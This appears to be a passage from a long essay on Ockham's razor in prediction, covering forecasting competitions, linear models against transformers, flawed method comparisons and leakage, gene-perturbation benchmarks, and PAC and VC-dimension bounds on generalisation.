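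Statisticians received the 1979 study badly when they discussed it at the Royal Statistical Society, as Hyndman recounts in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. Maurice Priestley maintained that each series obeys some model and that accuracy depends on identifying it. Chris Chatfield suspected that the two researchers were more comfortable with simple methods than with ARIMA. Makridakis responded with a competition that anyone could enter. The first M competition, in 1982, covered 1,001 series and 15 methods, and its first conclusion was that complex methods "do not necessarily provide more accurate forecasts than simpler ones". It also found that the ranking of methods depended on the error measure, and that averaging forecasts from several methods was more accurate than using the individual methods. M2 and M3 produced similar findings.

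Theta, which won M3, is a simple method, but its inventors' complicated description hid this. Hyndman and Billah showed in 2003 that it amounts to averaging a straight trend line with exponential smoothing. ForecastPro, a commercial program that did about as well, was complex, since it chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA for each series.

All of these series were short, with at most 132 observations in M1 and 126 in M3. A forecaster who fits a separate model to each series therefore has the same problem as someone estimating ten coefficients from 30 cases, where variance outweighs bias. Hyndman says this is why neural networks did poorly. In a 2006 contest on 111 of the M3 series, entrants submitted more than 60 algorithms, many of them neural networks, and none outperformed the original M3 contestants.

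A 2015 review by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong found 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex forecasts, according to Wharton Magazine. None of the papers found complex methods more accurate on balance, and in the 25 that gave figures, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average. One of the studies replaced the fitted weights in nine regression models of US presidential elections with equal weights, which cut the average error by 5%. An equal-weight index of all 27 variables in the nine models had an error 48% smaller than the typical model's.

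Green and Armstrong called a forecasting procedure simple if the people who use it can easily understand every step. This is a fifth meaning of "simple", and it doesn't depend on how many parts the procedure has. The election index uses more variables than any of the models it beat, and it probably did well because it had no weights to estimate and drew on more information. The summary also includes a warning to clients not to assume that "things are different now", and this advice looks worse today than when it was written.

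Three years later, sophisticated methods took the top two places in the M4 competition. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a program that combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent neural network, a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time (Smyl, 2020, *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*). The runner-up averaged seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, with a second algorithm setting the weights. Both trained one model across many series, which gave them far more data than fitting each series separately. But according to *The M4 Competition* (2018), all six entries that relied purely on machine learning were less accurate than the average of simple methods, and only one beat the last-value rule with a seasonal adjustment.

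Competitors in M5 forecast daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores over 28 days, along with totals by department, store, state and other groupings. The benchmark fitted exponential smoothing to each product in each store and added up the forecasts. YeonJun In, an undergraduate at Kyung Hee University in South Korea, won with boosted trees. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) calls the superiority of machine learning in M5 a reversal of the results of earlier contests. The top 50 teams all beat exponential smoothing by more than 14%. They could use prices, promotions and holidays as well as past sales, and could fit one model to thousands of related series.

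Only 415 of the 5,507 teams (7.5%) beat the exponential smoothing benchmark, and fewer than half beat the last-value rule. If every team had submitted its best attempt, 672 would have beaten exponential smoothing, which suggests that tests on earlier data often led teams to choose the wrong forecast.

The winning margin also depends on what is being forecast. The scoring gave equal weight to 12 levels of aggregation, so total sales for the whole company counted as much as all 30,490 series for single products in single stores combined. The top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by about 40% on the overall total, but by only about 3% on the three most detailed levels. Kolassa (2021) found in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* that the winner beat exponential smoothing on 58.5% of the series, and that exponential smoothing beat all of the top five entries on 19.3%.

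Kolassa, who works on retail forecasting at SAP, also asked whether a small gain in accuracy would change what a shop orders. If a product comes in packs of eight and the shelf is empty, forecasts of four and six both lead to an order of one pack. At one European retailer, only 18% of 929 products could be ordered singly, and the most common pack size was 12. But Kolassa didn't think M5 proved that simple methods are good enough for retailers in general, because its data came from Walmart. Walmart uses few promotions, which makes its sales unusually easy to forecast with exponential smoothing, and Kolassa expected complex methods to be more clearly superior where promotions are frequent.

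M6 moved to live forecasts of financial returns, which are much harder to predict. Every four weeks for a year, teams gave the probability that each of 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds would finish in each fifth of the ranking by return. The benchmark gave every fifth a probability of 20%. Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat it over the year, and three beat it in all 12 rounds. The average team's error was about 12% larger than the benchmark's. Even the 38 teams that beat it were overconfident, since outcomes they gave more than a 30% chance happened less often than they predicted.

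Averaging helped here, as it had in earlier rounds. The average of all the teams' forecasts had a lower error than the benchmark, although most individual teams did worse than the benchmark. Averaging pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, so it corrects some of the overconfidence, much as regularisation would.

### Linear models against transformers

While the M competitions moved towards machine learning, other researchers adapted transformers to long-range forecasts of electricity use, road traffic and weather. Zeng, Chen and colleagues challenged this work in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2023) with a model called DLinear. It splits the recent history into a smooth trend and a remainder, multiplies the values in each by fitted weights, and adds up the results. DLinear beat the leading transformers of the time on all nine datasets tested, often by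 a wide margin. On exchange rates, even repeating the last value beat the transformers.

Zeng and colleagues also shuffled the past values before feeding them to the models. The linear model got clearly worse, but the transformers' accuracy barely changed, so they can't have been making much use of the order, which is most of the information in a time series. DLinear is simple in form but not especially small. To predict the next 96 hours from the previous 336, each of its two parts needs 336 × 96, or 32,256, weights, while exponential smoothing needs a handful.

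The result showed a weakness in certain designs, and researchers soon found better ones. Nie and colleagues (2023) built PatchTST, a transformer that reads short stretches of a series instead of single time points and handles each series separately. It generally beat DLinear, especially on the larger datasets. Linear models are still respectable baselines. In a thesis on the M5 data, Bagdonas (2025) found that DLinear and a similar light model forecast about as well as heavier methods and easily beat the traditional statistical models.

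The next step was pretraining, as with tabular data. Amazon's Chronos, released in 2024, is a transformer. It was trained on a large collection of series and can forecast a new one without further fitting. Nixtla, a forecasting software company, tested the first version on more than 50,000 series, mostly from the M competitions, and found that averaging the forecasts of four traditional statistical methods was about 10% more accurate and also faster.

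Newer models have surpassed that benchmark. By late 2025, pretrained models such as Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-2.5 held the top places on GIFT-Eval, a collection of 23 forecasting datasets that Salesforce assembled. They were well ahead of exponential smoothing, ARIMA, DLinear and the rule that repeats last season's value. Pretraining data can include the public series used for testing, which would inflate the scores, so the GIFT-Eval leaderboard marks models with a known overlap.

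Pretrained models overcome the problem that made neural networks do poorly in the early contests. A series of 100 observations is too short to train a large network reliably, but a pretrained network has already learned patterns from many other series and uses those observations to identify which patterns apply.

### Do simple models degrade less?

Hand's argument implies that complex models should lose some of their advantage over simple ones, and sometimes do worse, when new cases differ from old ones. Researchers have since tested this on many tabular datasets, and it mostly doesn't hold.

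*TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks in areas such as finance, health and education, with training and test cases from different groups or settings. Models that did better on cases like the training data generally did better on the shifted cases too. Methods for making models robust reduced the drop in accuracy, but they also lowered accuracy on cases like the training data. A smaller drop does not by itself make a model better. A model that goes from 85% to 80% loses more accuracy than one that goes from 76% to 75%, but it is still more accurate on the shifted cases. If a lender predicts that every borrower will repay, the accuracy of its predictions changes only when the default rate does.

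The type of change matters. In the lender's case, a campaign aimed at students would change the mix of applicants, while a new policy of checking with employers would change the chance of default for applicants with the same facts. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the second type was more common in the tabular data they studied, and that accuracy before the change predicted accuracy after it much less well when the change was of this type. The second type also reversed the tree's lead in the example with 60 borrowers, so Hand's mechanism may well operate on some datasets even though it doesn't decide most comparisons.

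*TabReD* (Rubachev and colleagues, 2024) tested models on industrial datasets, using test data from a later period than the training data. The models ranked differently than they did on random splits. Boosted trees and relatively plain neural networks did best, while more sophisticated networks lost much of the advantage they had shown elsewhere. This fits Hand's warning about refinements, but the methods that held up are highly flexible by the standards of 2006.

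The *Beyond IID* comparison supports the same conclusion, because the methods that beat pretrained models on unfamiliar groups were tuned trees and neural networks, not linear formulas.

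## How comparisons of methods mislead

In every comparison reported so far, the choice of methods, datasets and score could have created or hidden a gap between simple and complex methods. Hand discussed this problem in a section of his 2006 article. Friedman rejected the article's main conclusion but wrote that this section should be required reading for practitioners and researchers.

### Skill, tuning and reused test data

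People who compare methods have often invented one of them. They know their own method better than its rivals, so it can come out ahead without anyone cheating. Hand thought experts in general have this bias, so someone who has spent years on neural networks will probably get better results from them than from anything else. He quoted Hoadley's "ping-pong theorem", which holds that if Hoadley's credit-scoring team gave the statistician Leo Breiman its data and its best result, Breiman could beat that result with random forests. If Breiman then revealed his result, the team could beat it with a scorecard.

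Friedman therefore ignores the apparent winner in such a study and looks at how the other methods rank, since the researchers presumably have less skill with those and less interest in them. Hand liked this advice and added that methods which usually do well, even if they seldom come first, deserve attention too. For his own table of ten datasets, Hand used error rates that other experts had published, because if he had run the neural networks himself and they had done badly, critics could have blamed his lack of skill.

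It is also hard to say what counts as one method. A neural network with a single hidden unit is very different from one with hundreds, and a linear method may do much better after someone removes the skew from the data. This is why the literature contains many different error rates for "the same" method on the same dataset.

Shared test data cause a further problem, because some methods will do well on a popular collection of datasets by chance. Suppose the lender tests 20 versions of a neural network on the 300 held-back loans, and each version has a true error of 15%. Each should make about 45 mistakes, give or take six. If the versions' mistakes were unrelated, the luckiest version would make only about 33, an error of 11%. A simple rule with the same true error, tested once, would probably show an error of about 15%, so the lender would see a gap of four points between two equally good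 methods. Versions of one method make many of the same mistakes, so the gap would be smaller, but it would still favour the method tested in more versions. That is usually the complex one, since it has more settings to adjust.

### Neural recommenders against old baselines

Recommender systems suggest films, products or articles to users based on people's past choices. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 for papers that proposed a deep-learning method for this task. They found 18, but could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort. They re-ran those seven experiments with simple methods added for comparison. One recommended the most popular items to everybody. Others looked for items similar to those the user had already chosen, or for users with similar tastes.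 The researchers tried 35 settings for each simple method.

Six of the seven neural methods did not consistently beat the simple ones. The table gives some of the results. The hit rate is the share of users for whom a hidden item that they had chosen appeared among the top five suggestions. Recall is the share of a user's hidden items that appeared among the top 20.

| Neural method | Test | Neural method's score | Best simple method's score | Tuned linear model's score |
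|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | Epinions, hit rate | 0.420 | 0.543 | not given |
| CMN | Pinterest, hit rate | 0.687 | 0.702 | not given |
| NeuMF | Pinterest, hit rate | 0.702 | 0.711 | not given |
| NeuMF | MovieLens, hit rate | 0.549 | 0.492 | 0.559 |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens, recall | 0.184 | 0.291 | not given |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall | 0.263 | 0.220 | 0.255 |

On the Epinions data, a list of the most popular items performed best, but the CMN paper had left it out of its comparison. The NeuMF paper tuned only one setting of the nearest-neighbour method it compared against, and used the test set to decide how long to train its own network. Later papers treated NeuMF as a strong method to beat, so its weak comparison affected theirs too.

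On the training and test sets that its inventors published, SpectralCF had a recall 50% higher than the best simple method. But popular items made up much more of that test set than they would in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the same data at random, as the original paper described, SpectralCF did slightly worse than recommending the most popular items.

Mult-VAE was the exception. It beat the simple methods by 10–20%, and it beat a well-tuned linear model by up to 5% on some measures. But on the Netflix data, Mult-VAE and the linear model were practically level on the measure the researchers had tuned both for. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

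These re-runs slightly favour the simple methods. Each neural method was compared with several simple ones, and the best of several has more chances to score well. The neural methods also kept the settings from their original papers, while the simple ones got a fresh search. So a result like 0.702 against 0.711 doesn't establish that the nearest-neighbour method is better, but it does undermine the claim that the neural method was an advance, which the original paper had to show.

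### Clinical models and leakage

In medicine, the usual comparison is between logistic regression and machine learning. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 282 such comparisons, taken from 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that tried both on the same patients. The reviewers judged each comparison by how well the models ranked patients by risk, using the same score as TabArena. They then checked each one for five possible sources of bias, such as an unsound test procedure or different predictors for the two methods.

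In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference between machine learning and logistic regression was zero. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by 0.34 on the reviewers' log-odds scale, enough to raise a ranking score of 0.75 to 0.81. The confidence interval for the first average runs from −0.18 to 0.18, so where logistic regression scores 0.75, the estimate is compatible with a machine learning score from about 0.71 to 0.78.

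The most common fault was an unclear or possibly biased test procedure, which the reviewers found in 48 of the 71 studies. Often the researchers had tuned settings or selected variables using all the data, a form of leakage in which information about the test cases reaches the model before the test.

Leakage can make a worthless rule look good. Suppose a researcher has records of 50 patients, half of whom recovered, and 5,000 yes-or-no facts about each patient that are unrelated to recovery. By chance, one of these facts will agree with the outcome for about 38 of the 50. If the researcher picks that fact using all 50 patients and then cross-validates the rule, every test group consists of patients already used to choose it. The estimated accuracy is about 76%, but the rule will be right for only half of new patients. Choosing the fact again within each training portion, without using the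 test group, would give an estimate of around 50%.

Tuning on all the data should help machine learning more than ordinary logistic regression, which has little or nothing to tune. But Christodoulou and colleagues also report practices that put regression at a disadvantage. Only seven studies clearly checked whether a predictor's effect was nonlinear, and 20 cut some or all continuous measurements, such as age, into categories, which throws information away. Single decision trees, used in 30 of the studies, lowered the average for machine learning because they did worse than its other methods. Most of the studies were small, with a median of 1,250 patients and eight cases of the rarer outcome per predictor. The earlier calculations of variance showed that a restricted formula has its best chance on small samples, so the review is a poor guide to results with a million records.

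Leakage is common outside medicine. In 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gathered evidence that it affected 294 papers in 17 scientific fields. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression. One mistake in this research was to fill in missing values using the training and test cases together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than decades-old regression models.

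### The effects of altering a gene

The same argument is going on now in biology, where the simple methods are under suspicion as well. Biologists can perturb a gene in a living cell, by switching it off or turning it up, and then measure the activity of thousands of other genes. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which make about 200 million pairs, too many to test them all. Researchers therefore train models to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. Some of these models, such as scGPT and scFoundation, are pretrained on measurements from millions of cells. Another, GEARS, is a neural network that uses existing knowledge of how genes are related.

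The models' inventors had reported good results, but they had compared their models with weak alternatives. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS's single-gene predictions with those of a neural network called CPA, a method that spreads an effect along an estimated network of genes, and a baseline that always predicts no change. CPA's designers never meant it to predict the effects of genes that were not in its training data. The linear model in scGPT's comparison seems to have predicted no change for any such gene.

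Those last two criticisms come from Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They tested seven deep-learning models on data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The additive baseline, which needed no training on pairs, adds together the changes that each gene causes alone. If another gene's activity is 2.0 in untreated cells, 3.0 after turning up gene A and 2.5 after turning up gene B, the baseline predicts 3.5 after turning up both. These figures are logarithms, so adding the changes means multiplying the effects. All seven models had larger errors than this baseline.

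The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. So the researchers also tested which models could. None did better than the baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline counts as predicting an interaction wherever the two separate effects add up to something large.

For a gene that nobody has altered before, there are no separate effects to add, so the simplest baseline is the average result of all the perturbations in the training data. None of the deep models consistently beat this average or a small linear model. A linear model that had first learned from the results of another perturbation experiment did consistently beat every other method.

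To limit the effect of their unequal skill with different models, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked each model's developers to review the code for the comparison. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the researchers kept the original version. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

### Scores that cannot see the difference

*PerturBench* had criticised several of these benchmarks in 2024 for relying on squared error alone. The published version of the study also used the correlation between the predicted and actual changes from untreated cells, and the ranking was much the same. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the biotechnology company Shift Bioscience, argue in *Diversity by Design* that both scores favour the average.

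Their first point is that any perturbation tends to change cells in some of the same ways. Suppose the change from untreated cells is the sum of a shared effect, with a variance of 4 across genes, and an uncorrelated effect specific to one perturbation, with a variance of 1. The average captures only the shared effect, yet its correlation with the actual change is √(4/5), or 0.89. A model that predicts both effects but adds noise with a variance of 1.25 also has a correlation of 0.89, even though its predictions of the specific effect have a correlation of 0.67 with the truth and the average doesn't predict that effect at all. The model's mean squared error is even worse than the average's, at 1.25 compared with 1.

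The model lost partly because of the score, but also because its predictions were too extreme for the information it had, and squared error penalises that. More regularisation would have fixed this. If the modeller had multiplied the predicted specific effect by 0.44, its squared error would have fallen to 0.56 and the model would have won easily.

They also point out that most perturbations change only a few genes. Suppose ten genes out of 1,000 change by one unit each. The average misses all ten, so its total squared error is 10. A repeat of the experiment would find all ten, but if its measurements have a noise variance of 0.02 per gene, its total error across all 1,000 genes is 20. Mejia and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They split the cells from each perturbation in half and used one half to predict the other. In one large dataset, this near-repeat had a higher ordinary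 squared error than the average. A score that ranks a repeat of the experiment below a prediction that ignores which gene was altered is a poor test of whether a model has learned what each gene does.

They proposed giving more weight to genes that distinguish a perturbation from the others, and measuring change from the average of all perturbed cells. On the resulting scale, a perfect prediction scores 1 and predicting the average scores zero or slightly less. They also retrained GEARS to minimise the weighted error. On unseen pairs of genes, its median score rose from −0.07 to 0.56. On unseen single genes the gain was smaller, and GEARS beat the average only on the 5% of perturbations that affected the most genes. The pairs test also left out the additive baseline. The objection about shared effects hardly applies to that baseline, because it makes a different prediction for every pair.

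*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* examines the question across 14 datasets and 13 scores. It concludes that deep models beat the average and the linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one, on scores that separate good predictions from uninformative ones.

In a November talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) accepted that shared effects raise the average's correlation, but they also listed a drawback for every alternative. A score that covers only the genes that changed most "lacks all negative examples", so it doesn't penalize the false positives of a model that predicts changes everywhere. The weighted scores have a milder form of this problem, since they keep the unchanged genes but give them little weight. Their weights also come from the results that the model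 is supposed to predict.

### Results from 2026

Larger studies have since found that each side is right about some tasks. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 scores. On most datasets, the correlation between predicted and actual gene activity was above 0.95 whatever the model, mainly because most genes hardly change. One deep model, PerturbNet, was clearly best at identifying the genes that changed most. Its list overlapped the true one by 56% on average, while most other methods did not reliably find the right genes on several datasets. But additive and linear baselines often beat the more complex models at predicting the effect of perturbing two genes together when the effect of at least one was already known. No method consistently made good predictions for a new type of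 cell.

*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, examined perturbations individually. Simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the cases and did poorly on about 30%. On those hard cases, deep models were better at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not how strongly. An overall average hides this advantage because easy cases dominate most test sets. Part of the advantage may come from how the hard cases were selected, though. If two methods are equally good but make different mistakes, the second will look better on the cases the first got most wrong. A fairer test would identify the hard cases in advance, and the results give some indication of which these are, since the baselines did worst where a perturbation's effect was unlike the average.

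The choice of data can also make simple methods look better than they are. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a majority vote for each gene, which predicts that gene's most common response. It was right 62–80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data.

Deep models can still do worse than a simple average when only the genes that change most are scored. *The Delta Gap* (2026) compared the average of the training data with two versions of GEARS on one widely used dataset. The average had a correlation of 0.27 with the actual changes, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for GEARS. On the 20 genes that changed most, the correlations were 0.31 for the average and 0.15 and 0.18 for GEARS. The same study also predicted each new perturbation from the most similar known ones. This scored 0.21 when similarity was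 judged by GEARS's own predictions, and 0.59 when it was judged by the true results, which no forecaster would have. So the average is far from the best possible on these data, and the difficulty lies in working out which known genes a new one resembles.

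## Guarantees for small classes of models

If the lender tests 20 equally good networks on the same 300 loans, the luckiest can look about four points better than it is. Fitting a model has the same problem on a larger scale, because a learning method compares many models on the same data and keeps one that did well. The best-known mathematical argument for Ockham's razor starts from a limit on how misleading this comparison can be, and the limit is tighter when the method has fewer models to choose from.

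### The limit for a finite class

Suppose the lender settles on a class of *N* models before seeing any records, then collects *m* loans, each drawn independently from the same source as future loans. The limit takes three steps to derive:

1. Take one model. Its training error is an average of *m* independent results, each right or wrong, so it is usually close to the model's out-of-sample error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the two differ by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2mε²).
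2. Any of the *N* models could be the misleading one. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any model is off by more than *ε* is at most 2N × e^(−2mε²).
3. Set this equal to *d*, the risk of failure that the lender will accept, and solve for *ε*:

ε = √( ln(2N/d) / (2m) )

With probability at least 1 − *d*, the training error and the out-of-sample error then differ by at most *ε* for every model in the class at once, so the bound holds however the lender picks among them. The table gives *ε* for 1,000 loans and *d* = 0.05.

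| Class | Number of models | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One model chosen in advance | 1 | 4.3 |
| Rules that use at most one of four yes-or-no facts | 10 | 5.5 |
| Any 1,000 models | 1,000 | 7.3 |
| All rules on four yes-or-no facts | 65,536 | 8.6 |
| All models that take exactly 100 bits to write down | 2¹⁰⁰ | 19.1 |

The margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm, so going from a thousand models to a million raises the margin from 7.3 points to just 9.4. Quadrupling the number of loans halves the margin.

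The same limit justifies choosing model A, the one with the lowest training error, even if another model in the class, B, is the best on new loans. A's out-of-sample error is at most its training error plus *ε*. A's training error is no higher than B's, which is at most B's out-of-sample error plus *ε*. So A's error on new loans is at most 2*ε* higher than B's.

These margins are wide. The missed-payments rule has a training error of 15% and belongs to the class of ten, so its error on new loans could be as high as 20.5%, which is worse than always guessing "repay". The limit is loose partly because it has to hold for any source of loans. For a single rule with a true error of 15%, the training error on 1,000 loans is off by more than 2.2 points only about one time in 20, but the guarantee's margin for one rule is 4.3 points. Step 2 also adds up the chances as if no two models ever had misleading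 training errors at the same time, although two rules that disagree about only one kind of applicant make nearly all the same mistakes.

### Occam algorithms

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a definition of learning. An algorithm learns a class of rules if, given enough cases and reasonable computing time, it will probably find a rule that is approximately correct. This became known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the data is a learning algorithm in Valiant's sense.

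They assumed that the data contain no noise, so some rule fits every case. The limit is then much tighter. A rule with an error above *ε* gets all *m* cases right with a probability below (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is less than e^(−εm). Adding up over *N* rules and solving as before gives

ε = ln(N/d) / m

For 1,000 rules, 1,000 cases and a *d* of 0.05, the bound is one percentage point instead of 7.3. The chapter *Occam's Razor* in Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's 1994 textbook on learning theory proves the result this way.

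Suppose that every rule is a string of bits and that the true rule takes *s* bits. Given *m* cases, an Occam algorithm returns, in reasonable time, a rule that fits all of them and takes at most *s*^*c* × *m*^*α* bits, where *c* is at least 1 and *α* is at least 0 but below 1. Because *α* is below 1, the rule becomes much shorter than the data as *m* grows. Anyone with the borrowers' facts and the short rule could reconstruct all *m* outcomes, so the algorithm has compressed them. A program that stores every past case also fits perfectly, but it isn't an Occam algorithm because its length grows in proportion to *m*.

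The proof works because there are few short rules. Fewer than 2^(*L*+1) strings have *L* bits or fewer, so limiting the length also limits *N*. Suppose the true rule takes 20 bits, *c* is 1 and *α* is one half. With 1,000 cases, the algorithm may return a rule of up to 632 bits, and the limit on its error is 44%, little better than random guessing. With 10,000 cases, the rule may take up to 2,000 bits and the limit on its error is 14%. With a million cases, the rule may take up to 20,000 bits and the limit is 1.4%.

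Blumer and his co-authors settled for a nearly shortest rule because, for some kinds of rule, finding the very shortest one that fits is NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient method for any NP-hard problem.

### Counting patterns instead of models

Counting models doesn't work for rules of the form "default if income is below *t*", because *t* can take infinitely many values. But on 1,000 borrowers with different incomes, these rules can produce only 1,001 different patterns of predictions. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that the argument can use the number of patterns instead of the number of models.

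Their measure of capacity, the VC dimension, depends on an idea called shattering. A class shatters a set of cases if, for every possible way of labelling those cases, some model in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Some examples:

- The income rule has a VC dimension of 1. It can label one borrower either way, but it can't predict "repay" for the poorer of two borrowers and "default" for the richer.
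- The rule "repay if debt is between *a* and *b*" has a VC dimension of 2. It can't shatter three borrowers, because any interval that contains the lowest and highest debts also contains the middle one.
- The ten rules that use at most one yes-or-no fact have a VC dimension of 3. Take three borrowers, each with a "yes" on a different fact and "no" on the other two. The rules can give them all eight patterns of labels. Four borrowers would need 16 patterns, and there are only ten rules.
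- A weighted formula with a cut-off has a VC dimension one higher than its number of facts, which makes 5 for the lender's four.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) that, computing time aside, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. They also worked out how many noise-free cases are enough. An error of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes about 1,300 cases for the income rule and about 6,400 for the weighted formula. With noisy data, the margin between training error and out-of-sample error is proportional to √((*V* − ln *d*)/*m*), where *V* is the VC dimension.

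Like the income rule, the sine formula has one adjustable number, but its VC dimension is infinite, so no such guarantee is possible for it. Vapnik took the razor to mean that the model with the fewest parameters is best, and therefore concluded that the razor is "misleading and perhaps should be discarded in the statistical theory of inference", as Sterkenburg reports.

### Structural risk minimisation

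A small class gives a tight margin but may not contain a good model. In 1974 Vapnik and Chervonenkis published a method that lets the data help to settle the size of the class. It is called structural risk minimisation, and it has three steps:

1. Before seeing the data, line up several classes, usually so that each contains the one before it.
2. Divide the acceptable risk of failure, *d*, among the classes.
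3. Work out the margin for each class from its share of *d*, then choose the model with the lowest sum of training error and margin. A model that belongs to several classes gets the smallest of their margins.

Suppose the lender considers the ten one-fact rules first and then all 65,536 rules, and splits a *d* of 0.05 equally between the two classes. The best one-fact rule has a training error of 15%, and suppose the best rule overall has 13%.

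| Loans | Best one-fact rule | Best of all 65,536 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 + 5.8 = 20.8 | 13 + 8.8 = 21.8 |
| 10,000 | 15 + 1.8 = 16.8 | 13 + 2.8 = 15.8 |

With 1,000 loans the method chooses the one-fact rule, and with 10,000 it chooses the more complicated one. The margin works like the penalty for each question in a decision tree, but the lender calculates it instead of tuning it by cross-validation. In practice the calculated margins are usually too wide to be the best penalty, and for many classes nobody knows the exact VC dimension.

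### What the guarantees leave out

The finite-class limit depends on how many models there are, not on how long each one is. It is the same 7.3 points for a thousand page-long rules as for a thousand one-line rules, as long as the lender chose them in advance. Judea Pearl, who worked out an early version of the argument in 1978, wrote that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis".

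Cosma Shalizi gives an extreme example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He numbers all possible programs in order and keeps only those whose number is *p*^(*p*^*p*) for some prime *p* no larger than the number of cases. With 1,000 cases there are 168 such primes. The program for *p* = 5 is about 7,250 bits long, and the one for *p* = 7 is about 2.3 million. Yet if any of the 168 programs classifies all 1,000 cases correctly, the noise-free limit puts its error below 1% with 95% confidence.

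Domingos objected in 1999 that a small class can also contain only bad models. If the lender used ten rules based on applicants' star signs, the margin would still be 5.5 points and both errors would be around 20%, so the lender could reliably conclude that star signs are useless. If a small set of models, chosen before seeing the data, contains one that fits well, we can trust that model, but the theory doesn't help us choose the set.

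The guarantee also requires the lender to choose the class of models before seeing the data. The program that stores the files of the 200 defaulters has a training error of zero and a real error of about 20%. Treated as a class of one model, it would have an out-of-sample error below 4.3% according to the first row of the table, but that bound doesn't apply because the lender built the class after seeing the data. For the same reason, the 95% is how often the whole procedure works, not the probability that one particular fitted model is within the margin.

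Finally, a tighter limit doesn't guarantee a lower error. Under structural risk minimisation, two rules with a training error of 15% could have ceilings of 20.8% and 23.8% because they come from different classes, but the rule with the higher ceiling might predict better. The second razor is a claim about which rule is likely to predict better, and these theorems don't establish that.

### Sterkenburg's argument from means to ends

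Sterkenburg accepts most of these points and defends a more modest razor. He argues that we should want a guarantee that training error is a good guide to error on new data and that the chosen model is close to the best in its class. Such a guarantee requires a simple class, meaning one with a low VC dimension, so we should keep the class simple. This argument does not assume that the true relationship is simple.

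Following this advice to its limit would mean choosing a class with a single model, which has the best possible guarantee but leaves nothing to learn. The lender therefore also has to use what they already know to judge when a class is too small. A lender who believes that debt matters only when income is low shouldn't use one-fact rules, however good their guarantee.

The 2026 sequel extends the argument to regularisation, for cases where nobody knows enough to pick a small class. This extension faces an objection from a 2022 result by Cevolani, Bargagli Stoffi and Gnecco. They compared structural risk minimisation with choosing the model with the lowest training error from a simple class and a complex class combined. Structural risk minimisation had a better guarantee when the truth lay in the simple class but a worse one when it lay in the complex class, which makes preferring simplicity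 look like a bet that the world is simple.

Sterkenburg replies that the possible gain from the bet is larger than the possible loss. In the lender's case, treating all 65,536 rules as one class gives every rule a margin of 8.6 points. Structural risk minimisation gives 5.8 points for the one-fact rules and 8.8 for the rest, so the lender could gain 2.8 points or lose 0.2. With more classes the gain can be larger. In an example with 100 nested classes, the limit for the 25th is about half what it would be without the division. If the bet fails, the lender can usually tell, because the method will return either a simple rule with a high training error or a rule from far down the list. Either result is a reason to start again with different classes.

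This is a good reason to put some classes ahead of others, but it applies equally to any ordering. If the lender put Shalizi's 168 programs first and the one-fact rules last, the arithmetic would favor the programs just as strongly. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the lender has to choose the order and that the theory can't justify one choice over another. The reason to put one-fact rules first has to come from what the lender knows about loans.

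The first premise of the extended argument has also not been proved. Sterkenburg proves that choosing the lowest training error can't give even the weaker guarantee that structural risk minimisation gives when the VC dimension is infinite. That rules out one method, but cross-validation might still provide a similar guarantee without an explicit penalty.

The guarantee is less necessary when the lender has a test set. After fitting, the lender has only one model left to check, so 1,000 fresh loans give a margin of 4.3 points however complicated that model is. A small class is therefore most useful when data are too scarce to set aside a large test set. Sterkenburg also leaves open what the argument implies for neural networks that fit their training data exactly and still predict well.

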